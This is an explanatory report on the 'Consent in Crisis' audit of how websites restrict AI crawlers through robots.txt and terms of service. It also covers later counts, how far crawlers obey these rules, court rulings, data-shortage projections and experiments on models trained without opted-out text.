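# "Consent in Crisis": website restrictions on AI crawlers and the supply of open training data

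## What did the study measure, and how?

Much of the text used to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, comes from public websites. Programs called crawlers visit web pages automatically and store this text, but since 2023 a growing number of website owners have told them to keep out. In July 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative published *Consent in Crisis*, the first large audit of these refusals. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, leads the group, which the Mozilla Foundation supports and describes as a volunteer research collective of more than 50 contributors in 15 countries. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three major training datasets. They concluded that between April 2023 and April 2024 the owners of sites supplying roughly 5% of the text began to bar at least one AI-related crawler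 completely, and that among the most important sites the share was roughly a quarter.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues presented a revised version of *Consent in Crisis* later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They kept the samples and the scoring, and added appendices on gaps in their historical data and on the limits of their forecast. They also moved one of the preprint's main findings, a comparison between web text and people's actual use of ChatGPT, to the back of the paper.

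### From a web page to a language model

A crawler, like those search engines use, downloads a page and then follows its links to download more. The non-profit Common Crawl runs a crawler named CCBot and gives away the pages it collects. It has stored hundreds of billions of pages since 2008 and publishes a new batch every month. Dataset builders download some of these batches and filter out duplicate pages, low-quality text and personal details such as addresses. The three datasets in the study, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, all began this way. A developer then splits the filtered text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains a model on them. Some companies also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot.

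C4 comes from pages that CCBot collected in April 2019, RefinedWeb from batches between 2008 and February 2023, and Dolma from batches between May 2020 and June 2023. A publisher who blocked crawlers in 2024 therefore did not remove any text from C4. When Longpre and colleagues count 5% of C4 as restricted, they mean that the sites that supplied that 5% now carry a ban. They leave open whether a new ban can apply to old copies, but it does affect later crawls if crawlers obey it.

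### Two ways for a website to refuse

Website owners can turn crawlers away in a text file called robots.txt or in their terms of service. Martijn Koster proposed the file in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, made it a formal internet standard in 2022. A crawler that follows the standard fetches robots.txt before anything else, looks for the group of lines that carries its own name (its user agent) and follows the rules underneath. A short file might look like this:

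```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
```

The lone slash stands for every page on the site, so the first group bars GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, from all of it. The second lets Googlebot, Google's search crawler, visit every page. The asterisk covers any crawler the file doesn't name, including Common Crawl's CCBot, and those crawlers may visit everything except the search pages. OpenAI, like anyone else, can therefore still download the pages CCBot collects from Common Crawl. To keep the pages out of AI training altogether, the owner would have to know and list every relevant crawler, or else ban all unnamed crawlers and lose the smaller search engines too.

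Nothing in the file stops a crawler that ignores it. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and they recommend security measures such as a login for anyone who wants to control access.

Terms of service are the legal conditions, written in ordinary language, that a site's owner sets for its use. Most crawlers ignore them, but they can make distinctions that robots.txt has no syntax for, such as permitting research but forbidding commercial use, or permitting quotation but forbidding a competing product.

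Which of the two binds a crawler's operator depends on the country. In the United States, robots.txt has so far had little legal force by itself. The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of reconfiguring GPTBot to bypass the robots.txt files on its websites, and argued that this violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Judge Sidney Stein (2025) rejected the argument in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. He reasoned that a robots.txt file amounts to a request, because it impedes a bot only if the bot's maker has chosen to make it obey. In a ruling three days earlier, the court had compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign (quoted in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* on Eric Goldman's blog).

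These rulings concern one statute, and other claims remain possible. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court named breach of contract among the claims open to a company that considers itself a victim of scraping, so terms of service may have some legal force. Chang and He (2025) argue in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* that an operator who sends a crawler to fetch robots.txt and then the pages has probably entered a contract by doing so, though they acknowledge that only litigation could settle the question.

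European law lets people mine online text and images unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court applied this rule to a photographer's suit against LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets for AI training. The stock photo agency that hosted his picture had forbidden scraping in plain language on its website, but the court held that this did not meet the requirement, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge in *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025). Open Future, in *LAION Round 2*, doubts that a court would decide the same way on a dispute from 2025, because the Hamburg judges considered the technology of 2021, before software that can extract meaning from such sentences was widespread. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its entry on *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*, lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of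 Justice. Robots.txt has more legal support in Europe than plain-language terms, because companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI promise to use crawlers that follow it. Even this is controversial, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes, since the file's original purpose had nothing to do with reserving rights.

### Which websites, and how far back

The researchers drew two samples, one to cover the large sites that supply an outsized share of the text and one to cover the millions of small sites. For the first, called the head sample, they took the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each of the three datasets. Because these lists overlap, the combined sample has about 3,950 domains. For the second, they picked 10,000 domains at random from the 10,136,147 that occur in all three datasets. Paid annotators then reviewed the whole head sample and 2,000 of the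 random domains by hand, recording each site's purpose, whether it has a paywall or advertisements, and where its terms of service are.

The random sample was drawn only from sites that appeared in all three datasets. About 64% of C4's 15.9 million domains did, but only 22% of Dolma's 45.2 million. Longpre and colleagues warn that the sample may therefore lean towards widely used or high-quality sites. Bans are more common among big sites than small ones, so if the sample's estimate for the rest of the web is wrong, it is probably too high.

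"Consent in Crisis" traced changes over time using the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old copies of web pages. The study collected monthly copies of each site's homepage, robots.txt and terms for the 100 months from January 2016 to April 2024, leaving out any domain it could not retrieve. The archive has gaps, which are larger for sites with few visitors. When a copy of a terms page is missing, the site can look as if it had no terms that month, so the early figures probably understate how many sites had terms and make the later rise look steeper than it was. There is also an error in the opposite direction. Some copies are incomplete because robots.txt kept out the archive's own crawler, so the most restrictive sites may be among those with the poorest data.

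### From a refusal to a percentage

The study places each robots.txt file on a scale of seven steps, separately for each crawler:

1. The site has no robots.txt.
2. The file restricts nothing.
3. It contains only a sitemap, a list of pages that helps crawlers find their way.
4. It adds a delay that crawlers should leave between requests.
5. It closes search results and similar pages.
6. It closes particular directories.
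7. It bars the crawler from the entire site.

Tokens count as "restricted" only at step 7, when a domain fully bars a crawler run by at least one tracked organisation. All of the domain's tokens then count as restricted. The tracked organisations are OpenAI, Google (for its AI agent, not its search crawler), Anthropic, Cohere and Meta, plus two non-profit archives, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

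This definition is broad because a full ban on any one crawler on the list makes a whole site restricted. The sample file above bars only GPTBot, yet every token on its site would count as restricted. The same would apply to a site that bars only the Internet Archive, even though preserving old pages is very different from training a model. (An appendix to the study omits the Internet Archive from the list, so it is not certain how the authors handled such sites.) The definition is also narrow, because a newspaper that closes its whole article directory but leaves the front page open stands at step 6 and counts as unrestricted. The percentage of restricted tokens is best read as the share of text from sites that have fully barred at least one crawler on the list. The share fully closed to any single developer on the list is no higher than that, and for most developers it is far lower.

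Terms of service needed a different method, because thousands of legal documents in successive versions are too many to read by hand. The researchers gave them to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's new flagship model, with separate prompts to determine whether the terms forbid competing services or redistribution, whether they allow commercial use, and whether they forbid crawling or AI. For each question, GPT-4o had to choose a category and quote the passage that supported its choice. The researchers compared its answers with their own labels for 100 sites per question. Precision (the share of its labels that were right) and recall (the share of the true labels that it found) were 0.92 for competing services, 0.85 for commercial use and 0.89 for crawling and AI, so roughly one document in ten got the wrong label.

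The true error rate may well be higher. The authors rewrote their prompts until the answers agreed with these same hand labels at least 85% of the time, so the final scores were not measured on new data. All the test sites also came from the random sample, while restrictive terms are far more common in the head. The category is also broad, since a clause that forbids scraping counts as restrictive even if it doesn't mention AI. Old boilerplate against price-comparison bots therefore counts the same as a 2024 clause against chatbots.

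To get a figure for a whole dataset, the study combines what it observed in the head with an estimate for everything else, the tail, which it takes from the random sample:

restricted share = (head's share of tokens × restricted share in the head) + (tail's share of tokens × restricted share in the tail)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the head holds 10% of a dataset's tokens and 30% of those are restricted, while only 3% of the tokens in the tail are. Then the share restricted in the whole dataset is 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 3% = 3% + 2.7% = 5.7%, and nearly half of it comes from the tail. An error of one percentage point in the tail's rate would change the total by 0.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the same error in the head's rate. The total therefore depends heavily on the random sample, which does not give a precise estimate for terms of service. The study's 95% confidence intervals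 for whole datasets are about ±2 percentage points for robots.txt and between ±15 and ±30 for terms.

Finally, the study forecasts restrictions a year ahead, to April 2025, using a SARIMA model (seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average), a standard tool for time series with a trend and a repeating cycle. The model predicts the next month's change from recent months' changes, its recent prediction errors, and what happened one cycle earlier. Software chose the settings by balancing closeness of fit against complexity. The paper describes a six-month cycle, but its coefficient tables imply cycles of two, six and sixteen months for the three datasets. A sixteen-month cycle in website owners' decisions is hard to explain.

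A more serious weakness is that the forecast extends a trend seen in fewer than twelve of the 100 months. The steep rise in bans began in mid-2023, after OpenAI introduced GPTBot. The model also does not account for possible lawsuits or changes in company practice. Longpre and colleagues call the absence of such events "a very strong assumption" and emphasize the current figures instead.

### Whose refusal it is

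Every figure in the study records what a site's administrators posted, but administrators often do not own the copyright in the site's content. A forum's operator, for example, can block GPTBot even if many members would gladly share their posts, or allow it even if many would object. The authors call robots.txt and terms of service "imperfect proxies" for the copyright holders.

"Consent in Crisis" does not claim that a site without restrictions has consented to anything. The audit classes a token as unrestricted if it found no full ban. Some small publishers may not know that crawlers collect their pages, or that they can object in a robots.txt file. The audit counts publishers' requests but does not track whether crawlers followed them, so its percentages would be the same even if a company ignored every request.

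## How much of the web did it find closed, and what have later counts shown?

In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma came from sites that fully barred at least one tracked crawler. Longpre and colleagues estimated that by April 2024 the share had risen to 5.0% for C4, 5.6% for Dolma and 6.6% for RefinedWeb. In the head sample, the share rose within a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the dataset.

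Large sites bar crawlers much more often than small ones, which is why the figures for the largest sites and for all sites are so far apart. When the researchers counted sites instead of text, they found a restrictive robots.txt on 38.4% of the 100 largest domains, 26.5% of the 2,000 largest and 3.4% of the random sample.

News publishers account for much of the difference. Half of the 2,000 largest domains are news sites or periodicals, compared with about one in twenty of the randomly sampled domains. By April 2024, nearly 45% of the news text in the head sample came from sites with a full ban, up from 3% a year earlier. News makes up nearly 40% of the text in C4's head. If the same rate holds there, news sites account for about 18 of the 28 percentage points restricted in that part of C4. Most sites that imposed a full ban had already blocked crawlers from some directories or from their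 search pages, though others had previously restricted nothing.

### Which crawlers the sites turned away

Sites supplying 25.9% of the text in C4's head fully barred OpenAI's crawler, the highest share for any crawler. The share was 13.3% for both Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI agent, 4.9% for Cohere, 4.1% for Meta and 3.2% for the Internet Archive. At least 12.6% of the text came from sites that fully barred OpenAI's crawler but not Common Crawl's CCBot, whose copies OpenAI can download.

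Some of this unevenness is deliberate, but much of it probably isn't. When a robots.txt file barred at least one other organisation, it barred OpenAI in 91.5% of cases, but Cohere and Meta in only about 52%. Longpre and colleagues suspect that many owners don't know about the smaller crawlers or can't keep their lists up to date. Some owners presumably meant to bar Anthropic but used the wrong name. On 4.5% of websites, the file barred "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", which Anthropic says are not its crawlers, but left out ClaudeBot, the one it documents.

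### Terms of service, and what people ask ChatGPT

Terms of service restricted far more text than robots.txt, but the estimates are rough. The restricted share of tokens was 43% ± 15 for C4, 52% ± 15 for Dolma and 53% ± 30 for RefinedWeb (95% margins), so the true share for RefinedWeb could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Most of these restrictions were not a reaction to chatbots. Crawling restrictions in terms of service grew by 26% to 53% over the previous year, so roughly two-thirds or more of the restricted text was already under such terms in 2023. Clauses that mention generative AI became common only in 2024.

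A site's terms and its robots.txt often disagree. Longpre and colleagues report a figure of 35.1% for sites with terms against crawling but no robots.txt, and 20.3% for sites with a restrictive robots.txt but no terms. These figures are hard to reconcile with their finding that almost every site in C4's head had both documents by 2024, and the paper doesn't make clear what they are percentages of. Disagreement between the two documents is still plausible, because robots.txt can express so little. Sites whose terms allowed only non-commercial use often barred crawlers in robots.txt as well, which blocked academic crawlers that the terms might have allowed.

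The study also compared web text with what people ask ChatGPT to do, using GPT-4o to classify 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of one million ChatGPT conversations. Fewer than 1% concerned news, although news supplies much of the text from C4's largest sources. More than 30% were requests for creative writing, such as stories and role-play, which is scarce in the web data. However, WildChat's users reached ChatGPT through a page on Hugging Face, a website for AI developers, so they may not be typical. A model may also use what it learned from news articles to answer a question that isn't about news. Longpre and colleagues caution against treating the comparison as strong evidence that chatbots don't compete with publishers, an issue that matters in American copyright law.

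### "Disappearing fast"

Kevin Roose covered the study for the New York Times under the headline "The Data That Powers A.I. Is Disappearing Fast", which the MIT Media Lab repeated on its website. His article, which Business Standard reprinted as *Data that powers artificial intelligence is disappearing a rapid pace*, reports the main numbers correctly: 5% of all data, 25% of data from the "highest-quality sources", and as much as 45% of C4 under restrictive terms. But the researchers chose the "highest-quality" sources by the amount of text they supply, not by its quality.

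The headline is misleading because only permission for new crawling shrank, and the copies already collected remained. In addition, more than nine-tenths of the text in the three datasets came from sites that did not fully ban any tracked crawler. Longpre described the change more accurately to Roose as "a rapid decline in consent to use data across the web".

404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable* gave the 5% as a share of the 14,000 websites, but it is a share of the text in whole datasets. The article also described a fully restricted site as one that allows no AI scraping, but a site counts as fully restricted if it bans just one crawler. Jones's (2024) Nature feature, *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?*, correctly gave the rise from under 3% to 20–33% as a share of tokens in the most-used web content.

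### Popular sites, news sites and misinformation

More recent studies mostly count websites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) checked the million sites that Chrome users visit most. In September 2025, 10.6% of them fully barred GPTBot, as did 13.4% of the top 100,000 and 25.2% of the top thousand. Slightly fewer of the million, 9.5%, barred Common Crawl's CCBot. Some of these owners probably object to crawlers in general, since 4.0% barred even Google's search crawler.

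The differences among news outlets are much larger. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked up 3,668 outlets on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates publishers for political slant and accuracy. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% barred GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. Of the politically neutral outlets, 58.0% barred it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

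*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found a similar gap in May 2025, using the same organisation's ratings. It compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites and checked whether they barred any of 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully barred at least one crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Popularity doesn't explain the gap, because 10 of the 14 most popular misinformation sites the researchers could reach barred none.

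Robots.txt may make the misinformation sites look more open than they are. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also requested each site's homepage while identifying themselves as ClaudeBot, and 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused the request. The gap reappeared when they counted only sites that refused both ClaudeBot and "Anthropic-AI", which included 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites.

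Training data could get worse if mostly good publishers block crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for this decline in FineWeb, a cleaned collection of English text from Common Crawl. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of tokens from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from strongly partisan outlets rose from 19.3% to 24.8% on the right and from 18.9% to 22.4% on the left.

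These figures are weak evidence about crawler bans, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say they do not infer a cause. Most bans date from 2023 or later, so a comparison that starts in 2020 includes several years of unrelated change. It is also unclear what the percentages are shares of. If they are shares of all of FineWeb, partisan outlets would supply nearly half of a general web dataset, which is implausible. Another of their measurements went the other way, with the share of FineWeb that an automated classifier rates as educational averaging 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% since.

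### Ordinary sites, and who writes the refusal

Refusals are rare outside the popular sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) studied the national domains of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, using site lists drawn mainly from recent Common Crawl batches. In October 2026, 3.4 million sites responded, and the share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

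Site owners often had not written the opt-outs themselves. Shoptet, which provides ready-made online shops, by default adds a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search but disallows AI training. Lawenda found the line on about 60% of Czech Shoptet shops. Without it, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84% instead of 3.82%. Archived copies of 25 shops' files suggest that Shoptet introduced the line in a single release in August or September 2026, so one company's decision probably produced most of the country's opt-outs within weeks.

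Across the five countries, the defaults of platforms and hosting companies account for between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs. Few owners opt out when they have to turn the setting on themselves. Only 0.19% of sites built with Squarespace use its setting, and at most 2.1% of those served through Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, use its ready-made robots.txt. Lawenda calls this reliance on defaults "delegated consent" and notes that a site also stays open without any decision by its owner if its platform adds no opt-out. Whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's own refusal is an open legal question in Europe.

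"Consent in Crisis" did not separate platform templates from robots.txt files that site owners wrote, so it can't show how many of the bans it counted were defaults. This is probably less of a problem for the large news sites in the head sample, which are less likely to use a shop or hosting template.

Lawenda also found that any list of sites derived from Common Crawl undercounts opt-outs, because sites that bar CCBot rarely get into the archive. To measure the effect, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's official register. Among those that responded, 2.94% of the sites on the Common Crawl list opted out, compared with 4.78% of the sites missing from it. The list therefore misses about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

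The 2024 audit also took its sites from datasets built from Common Crawl, but the effect is probably small. CCBot collected almost all of that text before the wave of bans, and in September 2022 only about 3% of the politically classified websites that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tracked barred it. A list made from Common Crawl's latest batches would be more misleading because it would omit many of the sites that bar CCBot, making the web seem less restricted than it is.

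Counts of restrictive terms of service depend heavily on the definition used. Lawenda searched for explicit refusals of AI training or text mining and found them on fewer than 0.1% of sites in every country. Longpre and colleagues had classed the terms of 15.7% of their random sites as restrictive. The samples differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the 2024 category is broader and includes any clause against scraping.

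### Why the counts differ

A newspaper with millions of pages counts the same as a small shop in a tally of websites, but for far more in a tally of tokens. The choice of sites also affects the result. In Lawenda's five countries, sites on a widely used popularity list opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the others. A count of bans on any AI crawler is at least as high as a count for GPTBot alone. The Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, for example, have licensing deals and admit OpenAI's crawlers but bar others, so they appear only in the broader count.

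The denominator can change the result even more. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of image-and-text training data, gives a rate of 97.1% for full bans on "anthropic-ai" in one sample, but this covers only the 1,739 items, out of more than 1.1 million, whose websites mention that crawler. The result also depends on the period counted. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) puts the share of publishers that block an OpenAI crawler at about 75%, but this includes any publisher that did so at any point, even if the rule covered only part of its site.

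*Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026), from AnswerIndex, a little-known publisher of crawler statistics, covers the 10,000 most popular sites on 25 November 2026. AnswerIndex first reported that 25.2% barred GPTBot, but it had counted 715 sites that refused to deliver their robots.txt file as barring every crawler. The robots.txt standard lets crawlers treat such a refusal as the absence of rules, so AnswerIndex removed these sites and restated the figure as 16.8% of 6,368 sites. On the same basis, 17.8% barred CCBot.

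### Did the forecast come true?

Longpre and colleagues forecast that a further 2 to 4 percentage points of all tokens would become restricted by April 2025, bringing the total to roughly 7–11%. Counts of websites can't test this forecast directly, because they don't show how much text each site supplies.

The closest match by tokens is *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), by Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues. They took FineWeb-Edu, the more educational part of FineWeb, and removed the text of every site that barred AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut its tokens by 8%. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from a project led by Antoine Bosselut, Imanol Schlag and Martin Jaggi, reports the same result as a drop from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion. The two projects share researchers and data, so this is effectively one measurement. In a larger multilingual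 dataset, the Apertus team lost only about 4%, from 47 trillion tokens to 45 trillion.

The 8% falls within the forecast range but doesn't confirm the forecast. FineWeb-Edu is a different dataset, and the Apertus team's list of crawlers adds those of ByteDance, Apple, Huawei and others but omits the Internet Archive's. Either difference could account for a few percentage points, even if no site added a ban after April 2024. Fan and colleagues call their figure consistent with the 2024 study's.

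A later token count by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti was much higher. They sampled FineWeb-Edu text from before 2024 and found that more than 20% of it came from pages whose domains barred CCBot from them by August 2025. However, they sampled only from the million most popular sites, and they checked individual pages, so a site that closed only one directory could count. Their figure can't be compared with the forecast either.

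The best evidence on the trend comes from Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, who used archived robots.txt files to track reputable news sites. The table gives the percentage of these sites that fully barred each crawler. A dash means the crawler was not among the ten most often barred.

| Crawler name | Sept 2023 | Jan 2024 | May 2024 | Sept 2024 | Jan 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
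| GPTBot | 16.3 | 45.1 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 52.0 | 52.5 |
| CCBot | 4.8 | 32.8 | 40.6 | 42.9 | 47.9 | 48.3 |
| Anthropic-AI | – | 3.7 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 39.5 | 43.6 |
| ClaudeBot | – | – | 6.5 | 17.2 | 38.0 | 42.2 |

Bans on GPTBot stopped spreading in May 2024, almost exactly when the forecast period began. Over the next year, publishers mainly added other crawlers to their block lists, and most of those that had barred Anthropic under the wrong name apparently added the right one. The 2024 study's scoring already treated a site that barred GPTBot as fully restricted, so barring more crawlers would not count as further restriction. The share of these sites that barred at least one AI crawler rose from 50% in January 2024 to nearly 60% in May 2025, much more slowly than before. Since news sites drove the original rise, the increase in restricted text may have been near or below the low end of the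 forecast.

A proper test would apply the 2024 definition to the same three datasets, using robots.txt files from April 2025. Even then, the margin of error would make it hard to tell a two-point rise from no rise.

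## Do the restrictions bring AI closer to a shortage of training data?

Developers have improved language models partly by training them on more text each year, but the supply of human-written text grows much more slowly. If both trends continue, the largest models will eventually need more human-written text than exists, a limit often called the data wall. The best-known forecast is *Will we run out of data?* (2024), by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (90% interval, 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), after adjusting for quality and for repeated training on the same text. The largest training datasets were then growing about 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, developers would be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval), or earlier if they trained small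 models on unusually large amounts of text to make them cheaper to run.

Website restrictions could bring that date forward if crawlers obey them and if the lost text is large or valuable enough to matter.

### Do crawlers obey?

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt, using two websites of their own. One site's robots.txt barred all crawlers, and the other's barred AI crawlers by name. Between September 2024 and March 2025, nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven obeyed, including the ones that collect training data for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. ByteDance's Bytespider downloaded robots.txt and then ignored it. The ninth, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, visited once without fetching the file.

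ChatGPT-User opens a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question that requires it, whereas GPTBot gathers text for training. When Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open pages on the two sites, both obeyed robots.txt. Most of the crawlers that outside companies run to fetch pages for apps in ChatGPT's store did not. Of the 23 that the researchers identified, 20 never downloaded robots.txt, and only one fetched and followed it properly.

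According to the marketing news site PPC Land, OpenAI has since promised in its documentation that its search crawler will honour a block, but it makes an exception for ChatGPT-User.

Robots.txt is even less effective at protecting text that a search engine has already stored. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler different invented details, such as a person's home town. They asked 18 chatbots about the sites and traced the details in each answer to the crawler that had received them. Chatbots often repeated details that only search engines' crawlers had received. Once a search engine or chatbot company had indexed a page, banning crawlers in robots.txt or taking the site offline did little to keep its content out of answers.

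Earlier research, as summarized in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), also found that crawlers comply less as the rules get stricter and that AI search crawlers rarely check robots.txt. Some of this behavior may come from impostors, since bots can easily use a known crawler's name.

Most of the violations therefore involve pages that a chatbot uses to answer a question. The big developers' training crawlers, which matter more for the data wall, did well in the one direct test, but that test relied on server logs, which can't identify a crawler that poses as an ordinary browser. The logs also can't show whether Google honours a refusal of AI training. Site owners refuse by listing the name "Google-Extended", which doesn't belong to a separate crawler. Googlebot still collects the pages for search, and outsiders can't see what Google does with them afterwards.

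Some sites block AI crawlers directly instead of relying on them to obey robots.txt. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found that 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked visitors that identified themselves as Anthropic's crawlers. Only 2% of those sites also named these crawlers in robots.txt, so counts based on robots.txt files miss many blocks. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers in its network. Lawenda points out that these blocks don't appear in a site's files.

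### How much sooner would the text run out?

Suppose that every crawler obeys. Let D be the size of the largest training dataset today, g the factor by which it grows each year, and S the stock of usable text. The dataset reaches the size of the stock after T years, when D × g^T = S, so

T = ln(S/D) / ln(g)

If restrictions remove a share r of the stock, only (1 − r) × S is left, and the date moves forward by

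ln(1/(1 − r)) / ln(g) years

S and D have dropped out, so the answer doesn't depend on how much text there is. The table uses the growth factor of 2.4 from Villalobos and colleagues and, for comparison, a lower one of 1.5.

| Share of text lost | Roughly corresponds to | Date moves forward, g = 2.4 | Date moves forward, g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Full robots.txt bans, whole datasets, April 2024 | 0.8 months | 1.8 months |
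| 30% | Full robots.txt bans, largest sites only | 4.9 months | 10.6 months |
| 50% | Restrictive terms of service, whole datasets | 9.5 months | 20.5 months |

When demand for training data more than doubles every year, losing half of all text brings a shortage forward by less than a year. The uncertainty about the total stock of text matters much more. At the same growth rate, the shortage would arrive 2.6 years later under the high estimate of 1,000 trillion tokens than under the low estimate of 100 trillion. Slower growth in demand would delay the shortage, but a given restriction would then bring it forward by more time.

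Even these figures probably overstate the effect on quantity, since developers can still use copies that archives made before a ban. Restrictions may also not reach the levels in the higher scenarios, because sites that block crawlers can lose traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

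The calculation's weak point is its assumption that all tokens are equally useful. Longpre and colleagues argue that the losses fall on the most current and carefully maintained sources, leaving crawlers that obey the restrictions with older text and a larger share of pages from shops and organisations. Giving restricted text a higher weight could allow for this. If each restricted token were worth five ordinary ones (an invented figure), losing 6% of the tokens would mean losing 24% of the value, and the projected shortage would come a little under four months earlier.

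A weight can't account for how recent text is, though, because no amount of text from 2019 contains last month's news. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that developers can partly make up for this by having the chatbot look up current pages when someone asks. The exception for user-requested visits therefore matters to both sides, because it gives the chatbot current information that its training data lacks and weakens the publisher's refusal.

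### Do models get worse without the restricted text?

Fan and colleagues measured the effect on models directly. They define the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between a model trained on all the data and an otherwise identical model trained without text from sites that had opted out. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on all of FineWeb-Edu, and an identical one on the compliant version, which has 8% fewer tokens. For a third model, they also removed text from 1,158 news publishers, roughly another 4%.

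The model trained on everything averaged 42.5 across ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the compliant model averaged 42.8. The paper reports an average of 42.6 for the model trained without news, but the ten scores it lists for that model average 42.75, which is also the compliant model's average before rounding.

The compliant model's small lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, where it scored 57.5 and the model trained on everything scored 52.2. On the other nine tests, the model trained on everything was slightly ahead, by 41.4 to 41.1. Neither difference means much, because the researchers trained only one model on each version of the data. Some tests were also too hard to reveal a gap between models this small. On CommonsenseQA, whose questions have five possible answers, all three models scored between 20 and 21, about what guessing would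 give.

More specific tests did show losses. On Pinocchio, a benchmark of factual knowledge, the compliant model did worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on statements altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and biomedical sites supply much of the structured material, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. But removing all news publishers did not lower the scores on Pinocchio's questions about politics or facts that change over time, where news ought to help most.

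To test the effect of individual subjects, the researchers took a compliant model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without text from particular groups of opted-out sites. Adding back medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central raised its score from 61.4 to 63.0 on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, and from 44.5 to 46.9 on Pinocchio's health and science questions. In a shorter version of the experiment, with 100 billion tokens in total, the Pinocchio score rose by only 0.6 points and the PubMedQA score fell slightly. Adding back news or mathematics and science sites made no consistent difference. Losing medical sites could plausibly weaken a model's medical knowledge, since a few large publishers hold much of the specialist literature, but there is little evidence of how much.

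Fan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions about facts reported in New York Times articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly and the compliant model 27.5%, where guessing would give 25%. A compliant model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens reached 30.2%, so more training on permitted text helped more on these questions than access to the newspaper did.

One reason is that text from the newspaper remained in the compliant dataset. The researchers searched both datasets for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with New York Times articles. These made up 0.354% of the full dataset and 0.267% of the compliant one, about three-quarters as much. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other websites had republished. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a developer honours robots.txt site by site. The loss could be larger if the articles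 and all their copies disappeared from the web.

Model size is another limit. Larger models memorize more of their training data, so a missing source may affect them more. Fan and colleagues also say their models were too small to reliably test performance in mathematics and science, which often requires reasoning.

The experiment also can't show how much the restrictions would hurt a developer who had already used every permitted page and wanted more, because none of the models came close to running out of text. The three main models each trained on 100 billion tokens, about 2% of the 4.5 trillion left in the compliant dataset. The comparison tests whether a different mixture of text makes a worse model, and at this size it did not make one worse at general knowledge.

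### Has progress stalled?

If a shortage of text were holding models back, the most direct sign would be slower progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict text they haven't seen. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

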